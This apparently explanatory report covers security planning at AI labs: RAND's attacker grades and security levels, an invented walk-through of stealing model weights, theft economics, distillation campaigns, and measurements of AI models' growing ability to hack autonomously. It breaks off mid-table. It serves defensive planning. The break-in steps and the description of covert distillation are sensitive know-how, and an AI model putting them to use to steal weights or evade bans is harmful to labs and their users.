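# AI-enabled cyberattack and security planning at AI labs

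## What does an AI lab have to protect, and against whom?

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold files and secrets that criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services want. Security planning at such a lab means deciding what to protect, which attackers to stop, and when the protection has to be ready. AI complicates this planning because attackers use it too. In an AI-enabled cyberattack, a model does some of the work that would otherwise require a skilled person, such as writing a deceptive email, finding a flaw in a program or running the break-in itself. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), provides a common vocabulary for this planning. It draws on interviews with about thirty security and AI specialists.

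### Model weights

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its job well, so they contain what the model has learned. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The resulting weights take up a few terabytes and fit on a handful of disks.

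Rebuilding such a model from nothing takes the training data, the chips and the methods. According to RAND, a thief with a copy of the weights needs only the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, and enough computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and in 2024 the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

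A stolen copy of a model is also outside the lab's control. Customers normally use a model through an API, a connection over which they send text and get text back while the weights stay on the lab's servers. This lets the lab watch for dangerous requests, block them and close the account. The lab can do none of this when a thief runs the model on their own machines. NTIA, a US government agency, makes the same point about openly released models, noting that there is less capacity to monitor misuse once people run a model on their own computers. The copy keeps any refusals that the lab trained into the model, but the thief can train them out.

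A lab cannot take back a stolen copy of its model. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A lab may not notice the theft, because a skilled intruder can copy the file and leave the original unaltered, as SecurityWeek points out.

### Code, methods and ideas

Source code, training data, and the know-how that makes models better or cheaper are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also a RAND study, calls this know-how "algorithmic insights" and illustrates its value with language models, where better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

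Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen research insight can help the thief build better models repeatedly, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who obtained this method before its publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards.

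Insights are also harder to protect than weights. A lab can confine its weights to a few guarded servers, and moving terabytes off those servers takes time and shows up in network traffic. Insights are spread across laptops, chat messages, slides and people's memories, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get at an insight, 38 of which carry over from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and former employees taking what they know to their next job. The experts in their workshop ranked this human side of espionage as the top concern, ahead of hacking.

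### How a break-in proceeds

The following break-in is invented, but real attackers have carried out steps very like these, and RAND lists the cases.

An engineer at a lab has an old media program on a home computer. The program has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make the computer run commands. Its maker released a patch, the update that fixes the flaw, more than two years ago, and the engineer never installed it. The attacker has an exploit, a working way to abuse the flaw, and uses it to get in. This is the first access. (Had the maker not known of the flaw, it would have been a zero-day, and no patch would have existed to install.)

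The attacker now plants a program that records keystrokes and waits for the engineer to type a work password. With these stolen credentials, the attacker can pass as a member of staff on the lab's network. LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, lost sensitive material this way. Many firms ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, but for about $400 a month criminals can rent kits that get around the most common versions.

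The engineer's account cannot reach the weights, so the attacker looks for one that can. The attacker finds a senior administrator's login details on a neglected test server. Attackers who broke into the Sands casino company found a systems engineer's credentials on such a server and used them to take over the rest of the network. Security people call moving from machine to machine "lateral movement" and gaining authority "privilege escalation".

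In the last step, exfiltration, the attacker sends the weights to an outside computer in small portions, slowly enough to pass for normal traffic.

Attackers can enter a lab's systems through one of its suppliers. The thieves who stole customers' financial data from the American retailer Target first broke into the company that maintained its heating and air conditioning.

### Five attackers and five levels

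RAND sorted the possible methods of stealing weights into 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Many are steps like the ones above. Others involve bribery, hidden microphones, a $180 USB cable with a concealed chip that lets an attacker control a computer remotely, or, at the extreme, soldiers seizing a data centre. Strong defences against one method do not make up for weak defences against another. For example, guarding a server well is little help if a researcher has left a second copy of the weights somewhere else.

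Few attackers can do all of this. RAND therefore grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and access behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop attackers with the same number. Each level has a list of measures that includes everything required at the levels below it. The table summarizes the levels and gives one measure for each.

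| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Typical examples | Level | One measure from the 2024 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 | IT staff install updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2 | Weights stay on servers, and nobody keeps them on a laptop |
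| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Even authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 | Hardware caps the data that can leave, for example at 5% of the weights' size per year |
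| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most | SL5 | Outside production use, weights sit on a completely isolated network |

The definitions are weaker than the numbering suggests. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" a crime syndicate, while an SL5 system is only one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024, though its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities.

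The specialists also agreed less about the higher security levels. RAND found that they largely agreed on the lists of measures for SL1 and SL2. For the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lists for those levels are a compromise between these views.

### A level and its list of measures

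A security level means that a system will probably stop a given grade of attacker. The list of measures for each level is a 2024 estimate of what that takes. If attackers of that grade improve and the list stays the same, a lab can have every measure on the SL3 list and no longer meet SL3.

To build the lists, RAND's experts scored how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company. A score of 1 meant a chance of up to 20 percent, and a score of 5 meant more than 80 percent. RAND then put each measure against a method on the list for the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 with that method.

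The experts scored bribing an employee, or persuading one to help, at 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3. A programme for catching disloyal staff therefore first appears on the SL3 list, and the SL2 list doesn't address insiders. If AI let a lone professional with $10,000 pick out discontented employees and approach dozens of them under false names, with a story tailored to each, and this worked one time in four, the score for OC2 would rise to 2. By RAND's rule, the insider programme would then belong at SL2, and a lab that had finished the old SL2 list would have a gap in its defences. The experts used the rule as a starting point and then adjusted the results by judgement, so a real revision would be less mechanical. In 2024, eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. If ordinary criminals learned to use these, measures aimed only at those eight methods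 would have to move to the lists for lower security levels.

Zero-days matter even more, because they affect how much protection a lab needs behind its first line of defence. RAND observes that defending against an attacker with two zero-days is very different from defending against one with fifty. It calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, where each independent layer should hold even if all the others fail. Those numbers depend on a guess about how many zero-days each attacker has, which is limited partly by price. In 2024, a zero-day sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An OC2 attacker's entire budget would buy one of the cheapest, and the most expensive cost more than an OC3 group could spend on a whole operation. If AI finds zero-days for a small fraction of those prices, an OC3 group can hold many of them, and two layers may be too few.

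RAND briefly anticipated some of this. It wrote that AI tools might strengthen many methods of attack. It expected spearphishing, which uses deceptive emails tailored to one recipient, to be among the first because language models were already automating work that had taken some human effort for each target. RAND described its scores as estimates of "current feasibility" and marked with an asterisk those attacks whose nature could change very rapidly. It said the lists would "likely require corrections and adjustments over time" but gave no timetable for making them.

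Later work from the same circle is more direct. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, members of the team behind the 2024 study warn that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with modest resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that their own assessments will need revisiting "as capabilities advance". These works don't measure how outdated the 2024 lists have become, but they do show that the lists were never meant to be permanent.

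If AI makes a criminal gang as dangerous as an intelligence agency, the gang could reasonably be reclassified as an OC4 attacker, which the SL4 list already covers. RAND's wording allows this, because it compares an operation with a team of a certain size, skill and budget without specifying whether that team has AI. The lists would then keep their meaning, but the lab would still need more protection than before against the same gang. Reclassifying also fails at the top of the scale, because the most capable states gain from AI too and there is no SL6 to move up to.

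When a lab says it has reached SL3, it could mean that it has put in place the measures RAND listed in 2024, which an auditor can check against that list. Or it could mean that it would probably stop a crime syndicate this year. To check that, the auditor also has to know what crime syndicates can now do.

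## Why does AI progress raise both the value of the weights and the strength of attackers?

As AI models get better at writing software, working through problems and acting without help, customers and governments will pay more for them. The models also get better at breaking into computers. A crime syndicate's abilities depend partly on the AI it can get, and that AI improves for the same reasons as the lab's own model.

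AI progress usually raises the value of the weights and the strength of attackers through different models. Attackers want to steal the lab's newest model, but they have to use models they can already access, which are often older or weaker. Progress therefore improves their tools later than it improves the models they want to steal.

### One set of skills

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic at first gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

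This is plausible because their method of searching for flaws is much like the way a programmer tracks down an ordinary bug. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and told the model, in essence, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where the program might fail and ran it to test the guess. It repeated this until it either had a bug report with a working demonstration or concluded that there was nothing to find.

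In one search, with no human help after the first instruction, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported stretch but not the start, which was harmless in nearly every case. The model found that a start value about two billion places off would overflow the arithmetic. OpenBSD would then treat the same number as both below one limit and above another, run code that is normally unreachable, and crash.

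Anyone repairing this flaw would have to understand all of that too. Defenders and attackers do the same work until the last step, when a defender writes a patch and an attacker writes an exploit.

Outsiders can't easily check what Anthropic says about its own training, and the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out security exercises in the training data. For *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen tests of cyber skill and judged the model a major advance in exploit development. That supports the claim of a large jump, but not Anthropic's explanation for it. If the explanation is right, a lab can't keep making its models better at software without also making them better at hacking.

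A lab can refuse to sell a model's hacking ability, but this does little to keep it from a thief. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have identical weights. Fable 5 went on general release with a broader set of classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests), while Mythos 5 stayed invitation-only. The classifiers are not part of the weights, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

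The same skills make the weights valuable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers more than training a model, but it gives an idea of what a competitor has to match. Governments are also customers. Anthropic supplies Claude Gov, a version that refuses fewer requests related to national security, on US secret and top-secret networks.

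For an intelligence service, the supply of zero-days may matter most. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs against OpenBSD, and the runs produced the flaw above and several dozen other findings. At RAND's 2024 prices, that sum would have bought only one of the cheapest zero-days. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the OpenBSD flaw only crashes machines, and buyers pay the most for flaws that let them take control.

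### When a theft is worth attempting

A simple inequality shows how the two effects combine. Let V be what the weights are worth to a particular thief, c the cost of one attempt, and p the chance that it succeeds. On average, an attempt pays when

p × V > c

which is the same as saying that p must exceed c / V. The cost covers staff, tools and the risk of getting caught.

Suppose a lab's weights are worth $20 million (an invented figure) to a criminal group, and an attempt to steal them costs $1 million, the most an OC3 group can spend on one operation. The group then needs at least a 5 percent chance of success to break even.

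| | V | c | An attempt pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $20 million | $1 million | 5% |
| V doubles | $40 million | $1 million | 2.5% |
| c halves | $20 million | $500,000 | 2.5% |
| Both | $40 million | $500,000 | 1.25% |

When the value doubles and the cost halves, the group needs only a quarter of its former chance of success to break even. Suppose a lab's defences hold p at 3 percent. At first the lab is a poor target, because a $1 million attempt has an expected return of $600,000. After both changes, a $500,000 attempt has an expected return of $1.2 million, and the lab would have to push p below 1.25 percent to become a poor target again. If better AI has also doubled p to 6 percent, the lab has to cut it by almost four fifths.

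Lower costs also bring in new attackers. A lone professional with $10,000 can't mount a $1 million operation, but could if AI made it cheap enough. Groups that already had the money can try more often. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have about an 18 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a failure may alert the lab or teach the attacker something.

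There is good evidence that c is falling but not of how much, and the halving in the table is an illustration, not an estimate. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to work faster and across more of a target's systems with fewer resources. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. However, finding a way in is only part of stealing weights.

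The inequality describes criminals better than states. A government may not value the weights in money, and may try to steal them even when success is unlikely. It may also decide against a cheap attempt because discovery would cause a diplomatic crisis.

### What a stolen model adds to the next attack

A thief who steals a model with strong cyber skills can use it to make later attacks cheaper, and those savings are part of V, the model's value to the thief. If a group plans ten more operations at $500,000 each and the stolen model cuts their cost by a fifth, the group saves $1 million. The savings grow as the model gets better at hacking, and they count toward V even if the thief never sells anything.

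A lab can monitor how customers use its model, but not how a thief runs stolen weights on their own machines. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, because some attacks look harmless in any single request and become visible only across many.

How much a stolen model helps a thief depends on which models the thief could already use. According to ai.rud.is, the freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. If so, a stolen Mythos 5 would add little to the thief's next attack. The thief also needs enough chips to run many copies at once, since a search like the one on OpenBSD takes hundreds or thousands of runs.

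### Why Anthropic expects protection to get harder

The appendix on weight security in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), as summarised by ai.rud.is, gives three reasons why protecting weights becomes harder over time.

Anthropic's first reason is a growing attack surface, the number of places where an intruder can try to get in. New computing capacity keeps coming online at different providers, and Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing about fourfold a year. This expansion raises p because some providers have less mature security than others, and a thief needs to breach only the weakest site that holds a copy of the weights.

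Cloud providers add another weakness because they run several customers' jobs on one machine and rely on a program called a virtual machine monitor to keep them apart. Carlini and colleagues report that the model Mythos Preview found a flaw in one of these monitors that would let a customer's job write into the memory of the machine hosting it, but did not manage to turn the flaw into a working exploit.

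Models are also improving faster than defences mature, so determined attackers have more skill than a lab can reliably defend against. This raises p and lowers c. When Carlini and colleagues published, after about a month of searching, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. People had to confirm each serious flaw before reporting it, and maintainers then had to write and release the fix. A month is a short time in which to judge the maintainers, but an attacker with the same model could find and exploit flaws within it.

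Finally, the value of the weights (V) rises as a lab closes the other routes to its model's abilities. Stricter checks on customers and defences against copying make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

These are a company's judgements about future trends, and the summary gives no rates for them. Outsiders can check the growth in computing sites fairly easily. The claim about incentives is the most speculative, and it depends on how good the other routes are.

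### Distillation as an alternative to theft

The main alternative is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains how covert campaigns do this at scale. The attackers use networks of fraudulent accounts and replace accounts that the lab bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The attackers send large numbers of prompts written to draw out a particular skill. They then train their own model directly on the answers, or have the lab's model write tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

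A developer with its own chips and engineers can get part of the weights' value through distillation, without a break-in. V in the inequality should therefore count only what theft adds. If the weights are worth $50 million to a rival and a distilled copy is worth $35 million, theft adds $15 million. At a 5 percent chance of success, the expected gain is $750,000, which does not cover the $1 million cost of an attempt. If the lab's defences reduce the distilled copy's worth to $10 million, theft adds $40 million and the expected gain rises to $2 million. Stronger defences against distillation therefore put more pressure on the lab's defences against theft.

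To make its models harder to copy, Anthropic shows customers a summary of a model's written reasoning instead of the full text, because a copy learns more from the reasoning than from the final answers. On Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases many of the passages the model writes between tool calls. To test these measures, Anthropic trained base models on the resulting transcripts. ai.rud.is reports that these models gained clearly less in coding and cyber skills, with mixed results in biology. In August, Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass. By October, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it had early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent.

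Outsiders cannot distill a model that the lab never offers to customers. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic does not intend to release a model it calls Model 2. An outsider who wants that model has to break in or recruit someone inside. The commentator thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

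Stealing access to a model is another substitute for stealing its weights, and it takes little effort. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done with a stolen copy of the weights.

It is less clear that people who lose one route will switch to another. Running fake accounts takes little money and mainly risks a ban, while breaking into a lab requires different skills and is a serious crime. The developers most likely to switch are those backed by a government's hackers.

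### How quickly stolen weights lose their value

V shrinks from the day of the theft, although the calculations so far treat it as fixed. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months.

A thief who steals a model to avoid paying for that level of performance might save $1 million a month at first. Six months later the same performance would cost about $277,000 a month, and after a year about $77,000. If the price keeps falling at this rate, 13-fold a year, the total savings equal the initial yearly rate divided by the natural logarithm of 13. That is about $4.7 million, or less than five months of savings at the initial rate. A thief who needs three months to get the model running loses almost half of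 that total.

Even this overstates the value of stolen weights, because the thief still has to pay for chips and electricity. Once others sell the same performance for less than it costs to run the stolen copy, the copy saves the thief nothing.

The rate of decline is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates by Erol and colleagues for two mathematics tests, on which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year. The thief's total savings equal less than four months of savings at the initial rate with the faster decline, and about ten months with the slower one.

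Competition has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. Epoch AI concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its models did not improve.

Although weights are becoming more valuable, any one file loses its commercial value within months. The lab keeps replacing it with a better one, so the newest file on its servers is always worth a great deal. A thief who wants to keep up has to steal repeatedly or stay hidden inside the network, which makes lasting access worth more than a single copy.

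Falling prices also apply only to abilities that labs sell. If every lab blocks requests for working exploits, customers can't buy the ability to produce them. That ability keeps its value to a thief until someone releases an equally capable model without the blocks.

### Which thieves still gain

Criminals are unlikely to profit much from running a stolen model as a cheap service. They need a lot of hardware, they compete with falling prices, and they can download a model that is nearly as good. Extortion suits them better because the ransom depends on how much the lab would lose if the model were published, and they don't have to run it.

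A rival developer with idle chips can gain much more from stolen weights. It can have the model running within days and benefit from it for the months before others catch up. It can also distil the stolen copy into its own models, with no risk of having its accounts banned and with access to the model's full reasoning.

An intelligence service may need a stolen model for only a few weeks. It can use the model to find zero-days in its targets' software and store them for later. They stay useful until someone discovers and patches them, and by then the model may be obsolete. Price declines also matter little to someone who wants to publish the weights or do harm with them, and if that person works at the lab, trying to steal them may cost almost nothing.

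In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its standard protections are not meant to stop three groups from stealing its model weights: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, and insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights.

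## How fast is AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks growing?

From late 2024 to early 2026, the length of hacking task that the best AI models could complete on their own doubled roughly every five months. Models released since April 2026 are ahead of this pace. They also solve nearly all the longest tasks in the tests used to measure that trend, so nobody has a reliable doubling time for them.

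The newest evidence is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government organisation. It reports that these two OpenAI models broke into AISI's most difficult simulated company network in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

### How to measure a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. The research non-profit METR developed this measure, and AISI applies it to hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains the procedure.

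AISI uses a suite of just under a hundred self-contained tasks. In each one, the model has to break into something to find a hidden string of characters, for example by working out what a program does without seeing its source code or by exploiting a flaw in a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses experts' time estimates for the rest.

It then runs each model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates, since models usually fail more often as tasks get longer. In its simplest form the curve is

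P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls off. AISI mostly uses a stricter threshold of 80 percent, which gives a shorter horizon. If k is 1, a model that solves half of all one-hour tasks solves 80 percent of 15-minute tasks.

By this method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. The 16 minutes is how long a human expert would take, and the model may be much faster or slower.

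Finally, AISI takes the models that were the best of their time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

H = H₀ × 2^(m / d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows about 5.9-fold in a year. AISI describes the curve as an imperfect model of past results, not a forecast.

### Estimates of the doubling time

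In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete with 50 percent success was doubling every eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December, called this doubling time an upper bound. That length had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months.

The first estimate covers the years since early 2023, while the second starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). The difference between the estimates therefore doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed in three months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar difference within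 a single study, which used 291 tasks and tested ten professional security experts for comparison. Its doubling time was 9.8 months for all models since 2019, but 5.7 months for those since 2024.

| Who measured | What and when | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber tasks since early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber tasks since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
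| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber tasks since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR, as analysed by AISI | Software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The recent estimates are fairly close, although the researchers used different tasks. METR's figure is for software engineering, which AISI describes as related to hacking but broader. The similar growth rates are consistent with Anthropic's explanation that hacking ability comes from general skill with software.

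Estimates of the horizon itself agree much less than estimates of its growth rate. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes work from June 2025 that used five existing sets of hacking tasks and found a doubling time of about five months. In that work, the best models had a 50 percent horizon of six minutes, while AISI's estimate at about the same time was over an hour. Peters gave models only one attempt at each task, which may explain part of the gap. A lab can therefore put more trust in these studies' growth rates than in any statement that models can do "three-hour" hacking tasks.

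The growth rates are uncertain too. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, equivalent to between 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold growth a year. This range does not account for errors in the task times. If every task takes experts twice as long as AISI thinks, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. But if AISI has overestimated only the long tasks, the horizons of recent models are too high and progress looks faster than it was. AISI also has the least data on long tasks. Only six take eight hours or more, and it has few human timings for them.

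Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, then beat both the 8-month and 4.7-month trends by a wide margin. AISI could not say whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. According to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on Mythos Preview and placed the model about seven months ahead of trend in developing exploits. Epoch AI found the gain in discovering vulnerabilities harder to judge because Anthropic's partners had also begun to spend far more on looking for them.

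### The effect of the token limit

AISI allows a model 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures horizons. The limit lets AISI compare old and new models. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

An attacker with money could afford far more than the limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at that rate 2.5 million tokens cost about $2. Even OC1, the weakest attacker category RAND defines, has up to $1,000 for one operation.

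AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the 80 percent horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours as of May. Lyptus found a similar effect at the 50 percent threshold, where the horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 million tokens to 10 million.

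A token limit affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI found that a task a person could do in a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. When a model fails a long task under a tight limit, it may simply have run out of tokens. But task length only loosely predicts token use, and newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens than their predecessors did. Mythos Preview finished all six of the longest tasks within the 2.5-million-token limit.

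The token limit also affects the doubling time, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about three months. This is only a rough indication, because the two results cover different periods and AISI has not published such a figure. Still, a lab planning against well-funded attackers should give more weight to the high-budget results, since those attackers will spend more than $2 a task.

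### What happens when models get full marks

Evaluators can't pin down a model's horizon without tasks that it fails. The fitted curve shows where success starts to drop, and if a model solves even the longest tasks every time, that point could be just beyond their length or far beyond it. Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The upper ends of both models' error ranges are therefore very high.

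When models solve every task in a test, their measured progress can look slower than it is. Suppose five models released four months apart have true horizons of 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours, doubling every four months. If the longest task takes 12 hours and evaluators record 12 hours for any model that solves everything, their results are 3, 6, 12, 12 and 12. An exponential curve fitted to those results has a doubling time of eight months, twice the true value. The evaluators could leave out the last two models, but their estimate would then cover only the period before those models came out.

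The small gains that followed Mythos Preview are hard to interpret. Epoch AI wrote in June that Mythos 5 "improves modestly on cyber benchmarks", and Anthropic says the later Mythos 5.1 meets or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. If scores on a test are already near the maximum, a modest gain could come from either a modest or a large improvement in ability.

AI developers replace hacking tests when their models become too good at them. OpenAI retired two older sets of tasks for this reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One of the replacements, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working exploits. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

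OpenAI suspects that this score is too high, because Astra may have seen some of these flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a test set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra took full control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and used fewer tokens. Astra also found and used two zero-days during these tests.

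Each new test can show that one model is better than another, but changing tests interrupts the time series. Estimating a doubling time requires measuring many models on the same tasks over years. METR (2026) makes the related point that many benchmarks based on human performance stop being useful as models get very good.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Stealing model weights takes many steps, but the tasks above mostly test one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model must explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine, work out how unfamiliar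 software functions, and finally copy sensitive data from a protected internal database.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but it was the harder of the two ranges for the models AISI tested.

In April 2026, an early version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI then received a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten. In AISI's first test of GPT-5.5, the model completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It later completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

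Ten attempts are too few to rank these models, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Results also depend on the token budget, since no model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, and AISI thought that going beyond 100 million would probably still help.

These ranges are much easier to attack than a real company. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to get past the outer defences. Nobody is watching for intruders, no software detects or blocks them, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. The designers also placed the vulnerabilities so that they form a route to the goal.

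Zero Energy, the range from December, removes some of these advantages. AISI built it in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. It has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route to the goal, so the models had to find their own. Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* that the range took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

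Twelve attempts is also a small sample, but a model with a 75 percent success rate would succeed in all 12 only about 3 percent of the time. The change was quick, as AISI was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The NCSC has since urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

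AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so it is unclear whether the newest Claude and Gemini models can do the same. AISI plans to test other labs' models.

### Attacks on real software

The security company Irregular tests models on current commercial software and devices, where nobody knows in advance whether an attack is possible. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 such challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days that the older model had missed, including one in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server.

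Irregular grades its challenges by how hard it expects them to be:

| Test by Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
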